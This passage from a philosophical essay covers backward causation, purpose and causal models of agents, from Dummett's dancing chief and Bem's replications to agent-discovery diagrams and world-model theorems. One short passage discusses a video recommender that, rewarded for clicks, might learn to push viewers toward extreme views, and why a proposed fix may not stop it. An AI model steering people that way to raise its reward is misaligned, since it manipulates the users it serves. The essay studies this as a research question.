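Dummett's reply, in *Bringing about the Past* (1964), has lasted better. He imagined a tribe whose young men spend two days travelling to hunt lions, two days hunting, and two days travelling home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, even though the hunt is over by the last two. To talk him out of the later dancing, we might tell him that the men were cowardly and then ask him to dance. If he dances, then dancing doesn't guarantee bravery, and if he finds that he can't, then dancing isn't in his power.

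This challenge works only if the chief can find out about the hunt before he decides whether to dance. Dummett concluded that the chief can't hold these three beliefs together: that his dancing goes with bravery, that he can dance or not as he chooses, and that he can learn what happened on the hunt independently of what he intends to do. If he gives up the third, he can keep the other two without contradiction. Backward causation is therefore coherent where nobody can check the effect before bringing about the cause.

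The philosopher Huw Price has applied this loophole to physics, where we often can't inspect a particle without disturbing it. He also takes up Dummett's question of why we don't ordinarily act for the sake of past ends. In *The practical arrow*, he supposes that a particular taste in doughnuts is a sign of a Berlin childhood. Someone watching a woman order that kind of doughnut can reasonably infer that she grew up there. But if she has forgotten where she grew up, she can't make herself a native Berliner by ordering it. If she orders it for that purpose, her order no longer depends on her childhood in the usual way, and the correlation breaks.

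Price explains the asymmetry by pointing out that we deliberate before we act, so he thinks the direction of causation partly reflects the direction in which agents like us live. Dummett thought the asymmetry was in nature, and that even an intelligent tree, able to observe but not to act, would notice it. Both can reject the future doughnut as a cause without settling this disagreement.

### Blocking the purchase after she has left

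We can extend Black and Dummett's test to people who go out for bread. Suppose that at ten past nine every morning, a prankster tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he persuades the shopkeeper to lock the door until the walker has come and gone. The walker knows nothing about this. Over 200 days, she sets out at nine on 180 and stays in bed with a cold on the other 20.

If purchases help to cause departures, she should set out more often on tails days, when a purchase can follow, than on heads days. If they don't, and the coin lands heads about half the time, she should set out on about 90 days of each kind. Surely we would find the second result. She will get tired of locked doors and may stop going by spring, but the doors she has already found locked would explain that, and it would reduce her departures equally on heads and tails days.

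Dummett's loophole doesn't help here, because anyone in the street can see that she has left before the prankster tosses his coin. A believer in backward causation could still say that the purchase causes her to leave on tails days and that something else always causes her to leave on heads days. That is consistent, but it means the purchase makes no difference to whether she leaves.

Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, follows John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan in using unreached goals to argue against backward causation, and considers a possible reply. When a foetus dies in an accident, one could say that a birth in another possible world, where the accident didn't happen, caused its development. Kodaj rejects this on the grounds that merely possible events can't do anything. The coin test also applies to errands that succeed, without assuming that they have the same kind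 of cause as those that fail.

### Experiments on future rewards

The social psychologist Daryl Bem ran something close to the coin test, hoping for the opposite result. He published nine experiments in 2011. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) describes them as purporting to show that random events can influence responses people have already made.

In Experiment 1, participants saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random only after the guess. If the guess was right, the participant saw the picture, and on some trials the picture was erotic. Participants guessed correctly on 828 of 1,560 erotic trials, 48 more than the 780 expected by chance. On the other trials they did no better than chance.

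Several groups then tried to repeat his results. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, repeated another of the nine experiments, which tested whether practising words after a memory test improves performance on that test. They ran three preregistered attempts, with methods fixed publicly in advance, and found no effect among 150 participants in total.

In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) report that the Transparent Psi Project repeated Bem's Experiment 1 in several laboratories. A panel agreed on the design beforehand. It consisted of 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who did not. Each participant made 36 guesses, 18 of them for erotic pictures, and the software sent the data straight to a public archive so that nobody could alter them unnoticed. Kekecs and colleagues planned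 to check the results at set points between 37,836 and 136,080 erotic trials, and to declare a result only if four statistical tests agreed. They concluded that Bem's finding did not replicate.

Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) ran three further online studies with 26,483 participants in total (*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*). They also had a random number generator guess in place of people to check whether the procedure itself produced false effects.

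| Experiment | Erotic trials | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bem's Experiment 1 (2011) | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Kekecs and colleagues | at least 37,836 | 49.89% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, Study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, Study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, Study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

Over 37,836 trials, Bem's success rate would give about 1,160 more correct guesses than chance, while the rate that Kekecs and colleagues found would give about 40 fewer. In Study 2, however, people scored slightly below chance (p = 0.013), as Walleczek and colleagues had predicted after looking at Study 1. The effect disappeared in the still larger Study 3, and the researchers consider a statistical false positive the more plausible explanation for the Study 2 result.

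Bem and his co-authors have also pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in support of the effect. But pooling doesn't remove biases in the original experiments, and the large preregistered studies are better evidence. Those studies show that people's choices don't noticeably track where a reward will appear when they have no present information about it, though they can't prove that no future event ever influences a choice. Even if Bem's figure had held up, it would have meant about three extra correct guesses in a hundred, whereas participants who were told which curtain to pick could be right every time.

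### Backward causation in physics

Some physicists and philosophers have proposed backward causation for entirely different reasons. Physicists can prepare pairs of *entangled* particles, whose measurement results are correlated even when the particles are far apart. The correlations are stronger than they could be if each particle carried its results from the source and neither measurement affected the other particle. Price suggests that a later measurement influences the particles at the earlier time when they were together, which would explain the correlations without any influence between distant places. He uses Dummett's loophole here, since nobody can check the particles' earlier state without making a measurement.

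In an experiment from 2000, Yoon-Ho Kim and colleagues detected one photon of each pair 8 nanoseconds before its partner, and its behaviour seemed to depend on how they later detected the partner. David Ellerman objects that reading this as backward causation wrongly assumes the photon was already in a definite state before the measurement. Ordinary quantum mechanics predicts the same results without backward causation, and no experiment has yet decided between the interpretations.

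Even if Price is right, it doesn't follow that buying bread causes anyone to leave the house. Philippe Eberhard and Ronald Ross proved that, if quantum mechanics is correct, nobody can use quantum effects to bypass the normal order of causes. But if purchases caused departures, someone watching her front door at nine could learn something about how a coin would land at ten past. And no one has explained how tiny influences on particles would add up to a walk towards one particular shop.

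### Future probabilities as causes

Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, defends future causes while conceding much of this. He accepts that actions often fail and still have their purposes, so the intended outcome can't cause them. He also thinks Dummett was wrong to look for causes among future events. In his view, the future contains only probabilities, and these might help to give a present action its purpose. He compares this to the horizon, where the curvature of the Earth and the behaviour of light make us see a line that isn't there. Similarly, something about the future might make a goal appear to exist there, even if the agent never reaches it.

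This avoids the problem of non-existent causes, but we can test probabilities too. Suppose that at eight o'clock, out of the walker's sight, the prankster chooses between a fair coin and one that nearly always lands heads. The walker's chance of getting bread is then about 50% on some days and close to zero on others, yet she still sets out for bread at nine on both. Poręba could reply that some other feature of the future matters, but he doesn't say which, and he leaves the details of this kind of causation for another time.

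He also offers a different option, on which having a concept is spread over time. A child who answers "twelve" to "five plus seven" may or may not understand addition, and her answers to later sums help determine whether she does. On this view, a person's purpose might likewise depend partly on what they do later. This is a reasonable view of concepts, but it doesn't require backward causation. The child's later answers may help settle whether she understood addition when she said "twelve", but they didn't cause her to say it. Similarly, a man's death in July may make a photograph from June the last one of him, but it didn't affect the taking of the photograph.

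## Causal diagrams of an agent that acts on predictions

People sometimes talk as if the future moved agents, even when they think that causes always come before their effects. In *Saving Time* (2021), Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives "agency is time travel" as his shortest definition of agency. He reasons that an agent models what its actions would lead to and chooses on that basis. In that sense, he writes, the consequence causes the action, even though the action comes first in ordinary time.

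The argument from unreached goals also applies to predictions, because agents can be wrong about the future. A trader who loses money must have acted on a forecast she already had, not on tomorrow's actual prices.

Garrabrant says much the same later in his essay, which critics of the slogan tend to miss. He proposes that an abstract model of the consequences comes causally before the choice, which comes before the physical consequences. On this account, the future doesn't have to cause the choice. The choice only seems to depend on its own consequences if we leave out the model, because a good model resembles what later happens.

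### A heater and an open window

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with equations that describe how each one depends on its direct causes. People usually draw these models as diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop them. To *intervene* on a variable is to set its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and then see how the variables that depend on it change.

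Suppose a room is at 14°C and the thermostat's dial is at 20°C. With the window shut, the heater warms the room by 4°C an hour. With the window open, the room reaches 16°C within the hour and gets no warmer. We need five variables for the first hour:

- **Dial:** 20°C.
- **Starting temperature:** 14°C.
- **Heater:** on if the starting temperature is below the dial setting, and otherwise off.
- **Window:** open or shut.
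- **Temperature after an hour:** with the heater on, 18°C if the window is shut and 16°C if it is open.

The heater has arrows coming in from the dial and the starting temperature. The temperature after an hour has arrows coming in from the starting temperature, the heater and the window. No arrow runs from the window to the heater, so if we intervene and open the window, the heater comes on just as before.

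| | Window shut | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| Heater at the start | on | on |
| Temperature after 1 hour | 18°C | 16°C |
| Temperature after 90 minutes | 20°C | 16°C |
| Heater after 90 minutes | off | on |

The window does affect the heater after 90 minutes, because by then the thermostat has measured a temperature difference caused by the window. That influence runs forward in time. To change what the heater does at the start, we have to change something it responds to at the start. The heater stays off if we turn the dial down to 12°C, or if we hold a hot cup against the thermostat so that it reads 22°C while the room is still cold.

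A thermostat like this makes no predictions. Suppose the owner replaces it with a controller that does, and that has to get the room to 20°C by seven in the morning. The controller stores a heating rate of 4°C an hour, predicts that 90 minutes will be enough, and starts the heater at half past five. If someone has left the window open, the controller still starts the heater at half past five, and at seven the room is at 16°C.

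Suppose the window is shut, but the owner has mistakenly told the controller that it is open. The controller predicts that the room can't get above 16°C. If its rule is not to burn fuel for a target it can't reach, it leaves the heater off, and at seven the room is still 14°C, although the heater would have brought it to the target.

In the controller's diagram, arrows run from the stored model to the prediction, from the prediction to the heater, and from the heater to the temperature at seven. The window also has an arrow to the temperature at seven, but it has none to the prediction unless the controller receives information about the window.

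The controller's prediction is usually right because an engineer once measured how fast the heater warms the room, and the heater and the walls haven't changed since. A defender of the slogan could take this accuracy to mean that a good enough model lets information about the future reach the present. There is something to this, but the accuracy comes from the past, as it does for the walker's belief about the shop.

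### Abstract copies in Pearl's diagrams

Garrabrant doesn't think Pearl's diagrams can properly express his solution, because some of its variables are rough versions of others. For example, we could describe the room at seven by its exact temperature or just by whether it is warm. The exact temperature determines whether the room is warm, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed description to the rough one. Garrabrant needs the opposite order, with a rough version of the consequences before the detailed physical consequences.

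If we draw the path from the rough version to the detailed one, we can also add a second copy of the rough version after the detailed one, since the detailed version determines it. The diagram then has two identical variables, one before the physical event and one after it, and Garrabrant asks what would stop us from swapping them.

He also points out that the best parts of Pearl's framework work poorly when one variable completely determines another. Pearl's methods depend on asking what happens when one variable changes and others stay fixed. But nobody can, for example, change whether a room is warm while holding its exact temperature at 16°C.

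This is less of a problem for the controller than it sounds, because its prediction can differ from the actual temperature and so is not a rough copy of it in Garrabrant's sense. With the window open, the prediction is 20°C and the temperature is 16°C. We can therefore treat the prediction as a separate physical variable inside the controller, with its own causes. We can't replace it with a summary of the result, because only the prediction affects the heater.

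The problem is more serious when a prediction can't fail. Garrabrant's main example is *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one. The predictor fills the box before you choose, yet if it never errs, your choice seems to determine what is in it. Garrabrant wants to say that an abstract model of your action comes before the predictor fills the box. He hoped to make such claims precise with Finite Factored Sets, a framework the essay introduces. Describing an ordinary agent, which makes mistakes, doesn't require this framework.

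### Adding an intention to the diagram

We know what is inside the controller because somebody built it, but a researcher who has only records of what happened in a house might want to find out whether anyone was controlling the heater. Compagno and Zennaro (2026) use this as their first example in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*. In their causal diagram, the weather and the heater both affect the temperature of a room, and neither affects the other. But in their small table of data, the room is always warm and the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad, a correlation that the diagram doesn't explain.

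If we try to fix the diagram by adding a variable for the occupant's intention, we create a cycle. The occupant checks the temperature and then decides about the heater, so we draw an arrow from temperature to intention and another from intention to heater. The diagram already has an arrow from heater to temperature, which completes the cycle. Standard causal models don't allow cycles, and this one also makes it look as if the warmth that results from heating causes the heating.

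We can remove the cycle by giving each variable a time. The temperature at six o'clock affects the intention just after six, which affects the heater, which affects the temperature at seven. The temperatures at six and seven are separate variables, and every arrow points forward in time.

Compagno and Zennaro accept that this works, but they want a method for data that don't record when things happened. They also object that it turns the agent into one more mechanism in the house, so that the diagram no longer separates what the house does by itself from what someone does to it. They propose an operation called an *intentional intervention*, which has two steps:

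1. Make a second copy of the causal model. Both copies share the same outside influences, such as the weather. The first copy describes what would have happened if the agent had not intervened, and the second describes what did happen.
2. In the second copy, replace the heater's usual equation with a rule that depends on the temperature in the first copy.

The resulting double model is called a *structural final model*. In the cold room example, the first copy contains the temperature without the agent, 14°C. Because of this, the agent switches the heater on, and the actual temperature, which is in the second copy, rises to 20°C. Arrows run from the first copy to the second but never back, so there is no cycle.

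The double model also explains why the heater's use is correlated with the weather. The agent turns the heater on because bad weather would otherwise make the room cold, and the same bad weather appears in the records. Researchers who trust their causal diagram can take such an unexpected correlation as a sign that an agent is at work. But the diagram is wrong if a sensor on the roof switches the heater on in bad weather.

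Compagno and Zennaro tested this on 10,000 simulated cases of a room that is warm if the weather is good, the heater is on, or both. The weather is good half the time, and the heater would come on by chance half the time. Their simulated agent turns the heater on if the room would have been cold without it, and off otherwise. Using a standard statistical test, they found the expected connection between heater and weather.

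But this rule is a poor way to keep a room warm. When the weather is bad and the heater would have come on by chance, the room would have been warm, so the agent turns the heater off and the room goes cold. Across the four equally likely combinations of weather and heater setting, the room is warm three times in four, as often as with no agent. An agent that left the heater alone whenever the room was going to be warm would succeed every time. The paper explicitly doesn't require agents to be rational, so this doesn't refute its method. But it shows that the test can detect an agent's response to the temperature even when the agent fails to control it well.

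The method also fails to detect some agents. An agent that set the heater at random would create no connection with the weather, though it might change how often the heater was on. An agent that always did exactly what the heater would have done anyway would have no detectable effect. Compagno and Zennaro compare this to a person lowering their arm exactly as fast as it would fall if anaesthetised.

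### Which effects does the agent want?

Davidson's example of the man at the cinema shows that knowing someone acted doesn't tell us their purpose. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno (2024) proposes finding out which effect of an action a person wants by blocking its effects one at a time. To learn whether athletes train to win medals, we could forbid them to enter competitions and see whether they keep training. If they train just as much, medals were not among their reasons.

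He insists that this does not involve backward causation, since boiling water doesn't turn on the stove beneath it. An action "listens" to some of its effects only in the sense that the agent acts to produce them.

Compagno and Zennaro simulated the same kind of test with a smoker. Smoking caused both pleasure and lung damage, but the simulated smoker was sensitive only to pleasure. Removing the damage did not change how often the smoker smoked, while removing the pleasure changed it sharply. According to their equations, smoking fell from about 60% of the time to zero.

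This separates the two effects, but only because the simulated smoker responds immediately to the true amount of pleasure, which a real smoker would not do. If a manufacturer secretly removed whatever makes cigarettes pleasant, a man who smokes purely for pleasure would still light the next one. He would quit only after some disappointing cigarettes, or after reading about the change. Similarly, the athletes in Compagno's example stop training because they hear about the ban. If the organisers cancelled next month's medals without telling anyone, the athletes would train just as hard this month.

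We could also run the test in reverse by falsely telling the athletes that there will be no medals. Those who train for medals should train less, even though the competition goes ahead. Compagno acknowledges the role of belief when he says that a woman turns on the stove only if she *believes* that it will boil the water, but his diagrams don't show the belief separately.

### What perfect knowledge hides

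Compagno and Zennaro leave beliefs out by assuming that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system, meaning which variables affect which. They also assume that the agent acts quickly compared with outside changes, so the weather stays the same while someone walks to the heater.

The rule for the heater uses the temperature the room would actually have had without the agent, so the agent has to predict that temperature correctly as well as know which variables affect which. The agent's expectation then always equals the actual value, and one variable in the diagram can stand for both. We can't ask which of the two drives the agent, because they never differ.

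The open window is such a case, and it concerns what heating would achieve. The rule for the heater uses only a prediction of what would happen without the agent, not of what will happen if the agent turns the heater on. Whoever writes the rule has to know that heating makes rooms warmer and choose the rule accordingly. An agent that doesn't know the window is open mistakenly expects heating to bring the room to 20°C, but the diagram has no variable for that expectation.

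Compagno and Zennaro admit in their appendix that expectations matter. They say that people turn on a heater when they expect to feel cold, even if the sun is shining, and that someone who misjudged this would turn it on unnecessarily. They set such cases aside because they assume perfect knowledge, but suggest that later work could drop this assumption. They also warn that if either the agent or the researcher has the wrong causal model, it may be impossible to work out the agent's intentions from data alone.

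Dropping it creates a problem because their definition requires the goal to be a real effect of the action. Suppose a man carries a lucky coin in order to win the lottery. The coin has no effect on the lottery, so the true causal diagram has no arrow from carrying the coin to winning, and winning can't count as his goal. This is the problem of impossible goals again. The man's own causal model does contain the arrow, and we need that model to explain why he carries the coin.

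We can fix this by adding a variable for what the agent expects. The expectation depends on the agent's observations and stored knowledge, and the action depends on the expectation. We can then change the expectation without changing the room, for instance by giving the agent a faulty thermometer, or change the room without changing the expectation. An ordinary time-indexed diagram can include this variable if we know when things happened. The double model is more useful for records without times, but it would also need the variable.

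### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to make a profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set different prices if its customers cared less about price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider.

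The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time, either by going right when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1). If it chooses left, it gets the cheese 30% of the time.

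| Chance of going the way it chose | Chance the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | right |

A mouse that wants cheese should change its choice as the table shows. Kenton and colleagues draw this by pairing every variable with a second variable that represents the rule governing the first. In this example, the rules determine how the mouse slips, where the cheese goes, and how the mouse chooses. Arrows run from the first two rules to the third, because the mouse would choose differently if either of those rules were different.

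These arrows connect standing rules rather than single events. They seem to point backwards in time because the mouse chooses before it slips and before it finds the cheese, and Kenton and colleagues note that this matches Garrabrant's slogan. But the rule for placing the cheese was already in force on earlier days, when the mouse learned it. A more detailed diagram would run from the rule to the cheese's earlier locations, then to what the mouse has learned, and then to its choice today.

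So the test works only if the mouse can learn about the change. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left for a single trial, with no smell or other clue. The mouse still chooses right, and it gets the cheese only if it slips, which happens one time in four. If the experimenter instead starts putting the cheese on the left on most days, a mouse that learns from experience will start to choose left. Kenton and colleagues call the first change a *post-policy* intervention, because it comes after the agent has settled on its policy and the agent can't adapt to it. The second is a *pre-policy* intervention, which comes before the agent settles on its policy, so the agent takes it into account.

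Only the second kind can reveal an agent under their definition, but a failure to adapt is hard to interpret. A mouse that keeps going right may not care about cheese, or it may care but learn slowly. Their proof that the method correctly identifies every agent avoids this difficulty by assuming that agents always respond to a change with the best available policy. A real mouse needs time to adapt, so an experimenter has to decide how long to wait.

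The method can also separate what an agent wants from what it only uses as a means. The mouse adapts to the ice because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter makes position irrelevant, for example by handing out cheese at random, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only for getting the cheese. Compagno's test with the athletes has a similar purpose.

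By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if heaters had worked that way, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the program's policy is usually fixed once training ends. A program that could learn about such changes while in use would count as an agent by itself.

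This account seems right about where the thermostat's usefulness comes from, but it makes agency depend on where we draw the boundary. It also leaves open how an agent adapts, including whether it must contain a world model, which is a question to address with theorems.

Kenton and colleagues apply their diagrams to a program that recommends videos. A program rewarded for clicks might learn to push people towards extreme views, because extreme viewers are easier to predict. One proposed solution is to reward the program for the clicks that a model of the viewer predicts, so that changing the actual viewer doesn't increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues show that whether this works depends on where the model came from. If engineers built it from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations, then a change in how videos affect people would change the records, the model's predictions,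 and finally the program's recommendations. The program would still be adapting to the way its recommendations change people, even though it receives only predictions and not the viewer's actual reactions.

### Predictions that include one's own act

So far, the agent has predicted what the world will do. An agent that predicts the whole future also has to predict its own action, which may depend on the prediction.

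Suppose a woman wants the room to be at 20°C by seven, and she turns on the heater if she predicts that the room will be colder than that. A prediction of either 14°C or 20°C will then be wrong. If she predicts 14°C, she turns on the heater and the room reaches 20°C. If she predicts 20°C, she leaves the heater off and the room stays at 14°C.

In general, let *x* be the prediction and *g*(*x*) be what happens when the agent acts on it. The prediction is correct only if *g*(*x*) = *x*, which makes *x* a *fixed point* of *g*. In the woman's case, *g*(14) = 20 and *g*(20) = 14, so neither value is a fixed point.

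The philosopher Jenann Ismael gives a purer case in *The Open Universe*, in which a computer that stores every known fact about the world is asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if it displays "yes", the correct answer was "no". The computer fails because giving the answer changes the fact that the answer is about, which Ismael calls *negative interference*. It doesn't lack information, since another computer could answer correctly, and so could this one at any other time.

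In *positive interference*, a prediction helps to make itself true. If the computer is asked whether it is about to display "yes", either answer will be correct. Similarly, an influential analyst's prediction that a share price will rise can drive the price up. Such cases have more than one fixed point, so requiring a prediction to be correct doesn't determine which prediction to make.

When the prediction is a quantity, there may be a fixed point, an intermediate value that comes true when people act on the forecast. Suppose an app forecasts the delay on a bridge, and drivers who see a long delay go another way. If the app forecasts *x* minutes, the actual delay is 40 − 0.6*x* minutes. A forecast of 40 minutes sends so many drivers away that the delay is only 16 minutes, but a forecast of 25 minutes produces a delay of 25 minutes. To find that fixed point, the app has to account for the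 effect of its own forecast.

The woman with the heater can avoid a fixed-point problem by making two conditional predictions, that the room will be 20°C if she turns on the heater and 14°C if she doesn't. Both can be true at once, and neither depends on what she decides. She then chooses to heat the room and only then predicts that it will be warm. This is why Garrabrant's order of model, choice and consequence usually involves no loop. A loop does arise when somebody else acts on a prediction of her choice, as in Newcomb's problem, or when she reacts to hearing such a prediction. In one of Ismael's examples, you decide to play safe, your partner says they knew you would, and you angrily do the opposite.

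Until you act, you can use any prediction about your own action as a reason to do something else. Ismael therefore argues that you can't treat that action as a settled fact to be known in advance. She thinks this explains why the future feels open to us in a way that an unexplored landscape doesn't. She adds that there is no paradox in the physics, where one event simply follows another.

Her argument works well for someone who is still making up their mind, but is less convincing once they have decided. A woman who intends to turn on the heater at half past five can normally rely on the prediction that she will, and arrange her morning around it, because she has no reason to overturn the prediction even though she could.

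Positive interference causes a different problem, because acting on a false belief can make the resulting prediction come true. Suppose the heater works, but the woman believes that it is broken. She predicts that the room will be at 14°C at seven, leaves the heater off, and turns out to be right. If she had believed that the heater worked, she would have predicted 20°C, switched it on, and also been right. She will therefore never discover that her model of the heater is wrong by checking her prediction against the thermometer every morning.

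## Whether pursuing goals requires a model of the world

An agent that chooses actions by predicting their results needs a world model. Many people go further and claim that anything that pursues a goal must contain such a model. A thermostat seems to be a counterexample because it makes no predictions, but they can reply that it hardly counts as pursuing a goal. Several researchers have tried to prove that anything good enough at reaching goals has a model, and others have looked for skilled behaviour that works without one.

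### Rosen's anticipatory systems

In *Anticipatory Systems* (1985), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and that can change its state now according to the model's predictions about a later time. In his example, a walker in the woods sees a bear on the path and turns back. Rosen argued that the walker responds both to the sight of the bear and to a prediction of what would happen if he went on.

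Rosen also applied the idea to trees that shed their leaves before winter. Shortening days trigger this. Short days don't harm a tree by themselves, so he treated the response as a model that links day length to coming cold. Edwin Matzke reported in 1936 that some trees near street lamps kept their leaves longer in autumn. Winter still came for those trees, so they were responding to the light and not to the later cold.

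Evolution has tied leaf fall to day length, so a tree can drop its leaves without representing cold or working anything out. It is hard to see what calling this link a "model" adds. If one fixed link counts as a model, almost every living thing has one, and the claim that goal-directed systems contain models becomes true but uninformative. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, gives a similar example in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). He says biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and keeping an internal model of its surroundings, but describe it with simple dynamical equations.

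### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt at a proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that successful control requires making a model. They concluded that the brain, insofar as it regulates well, must learn by forming models of its environment.

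They measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which is low when the same outcome nearly always occurs. Suppose a woman is trying to keep her shower at a steady temperature while the water pressure changes, and she can see the pressure on a gauge. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that at low pressure she sometimes opens the hot tap halfway and sometimes fully, and that these settings give different temperatures.
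2. She could then make the temperature more uniform by always using the setting that gives the more common temperature. So if she is already doing as well as possible, all the settings she uses at low pressure must give the same temperature.
3. If several settings give the same temperature, she gains nothing by varying them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore uses one setting for each pressure.

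The "model" in the theorem is only this rule, which assigns one action to each state of the system. It need not include any information about how water pressure affects temperature. If one tap setting worked at every pressure, a rule of never touching the tap would also count as a model. The measure of success is also odd because it rewards only consistency. A regulator that made the water scalding hot would get a perfect score if the temperature were the same every morning.

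John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He points out that their proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so it could copy its input to its output and still count as a model. Conant and Ashby concede that some of the best regulators are not models, but they describe these as unnecessarily complex.

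Conant and Ashby's example of a cow shows that anticipation may need only a simple mechanism. A centre in the cow's brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat if its blood cools, but nerves in the skin usually detect cold air before that happens. When researchers blow ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. A fixed reflex would be enough to produce this response.

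Wentworth also proves a theorem of his own, which requires something closer to a real model. For example, a buyer might inspect a warehouse in the morning and learn only in the afternoon what the customer wants. She has to decide well, but she can keep only a short note from the inspection. If the customer might ask for many different things, the note has to record everything about the stock that could affect any of those decisions. Wentworth proves that the shortest sufficient note is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the warehouse, given what she saw. The result depends on her deciding as well as possible, getting information in stages, having to keep her notes short, and facing a wide enough range of possible decisions.

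In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker result that applies to every successful regulator. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as it receives sensory input. They acknowledge that these beliefs may be trivial, which allows the theorem to cover systems that manage with no apparent model. The result is also about how we can describe a regulator, so it doesn't show that the regulator contains a model.

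### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Another theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), requires the agent to pursue many different goals reasonably well, rather than to be as good as possible. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The paper defines a world model as an approximate list of these probabilities.

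Their agent is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that maps a goal and the history so far to an action. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may also have to reach several such goals in order, and the number of goals in a sequence is the sequence's *depth*. Sometimes the agent can choose between sequences, as when a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer.

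A *regret bound* limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a maximum failure rate of 20% must achieve it at least 64% of the time. Richens and colleagues write this maximum failure rate as δ and require the bound to hold for every goal up to some depth.

Suppose that a robot on an icy floor tries to step from the middle square to the right-hand one, and that it succeeds 75% of the time. Researchers want to find this number, but they can only set goals for the robot and watch its first move. They let it choose between two tasks:

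- **Low count:** first move left. Then try the step from the middle 20 times, returning there after each attempt, and succeed at most *k* times.
- **High count:** first move right. Then make the same 20 attempts, but succeed more than *k* times.

The robot's first move shows which task it has chosen and doesn't affect the 20 attempts. When *k* is 5, the robot should choose the high count, because a high count is almost certain. The researchers then raise *k* by one at a time. The chance of at most 14 successes is 38%, and the chance of at most 15 is 59%, so a robot that chooses perfectly switches to the low count when *k* reaches 15. Dividing 15 by 20 gives 75%. (The published procedure subtracts a half first, which gives 72.5%.) A robot with a maximum failure rate of 20% has to switch at the same point, because the wrong task would succeed less than 80% as often as the right one.

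By repeating this for every state, action and result, the researchers can recover the whole list of probabilities. More attempts make the estimate finer, and each attempt adds two to the depth of the goal. If *p* is the true probability and *n* the depth, the error is at most √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For the icy step, this gives the following limits, in percentage points:

| Attempts | Depth of the goal | Largest error if δ is 20% | Largest error if δ is 90% |
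|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 10.8 | 30.6 |
| 200 | 401 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| 2,000 | 4,001 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must make choices that reveal an accurate model, provided it can sustain that performance on very long sequences of goals. The theorem requires less knowledge of rare events. If a step goes wrong one time in a hundred, an agent limited to sequences of 41 goals could act as if that step never went wrong.

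### Agents with only immediate goals

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the very next state, even its perfect choices put no limits on the probability that any given action leads to any given state. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. If a robot steps right to reach a charger, the chance of success might be 90% for right and 10% for left, or 2% for right and 1% for left. The chances might even be equal, since either action would then be a perfect choice.

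A goal-seeking system's choices contain some information. If it goes right, for example, its choice shows that left is no better than right. But a ranking of actions contains much less information than a world model, and many simple goal-seeking systems need only the ranking.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then tried to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 15.7 percentage points with the least training to 3.4 with the most.

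The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Each one failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked well on average. This matters for applying the theorem because real agents also have gaps in what they can do. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that nobody should expect a general agent to know its whole environment, and that failures often come from a single critical step, such as logging in to a website. It proposes identifying which pieces of a world model an agent needs for its actual goals.

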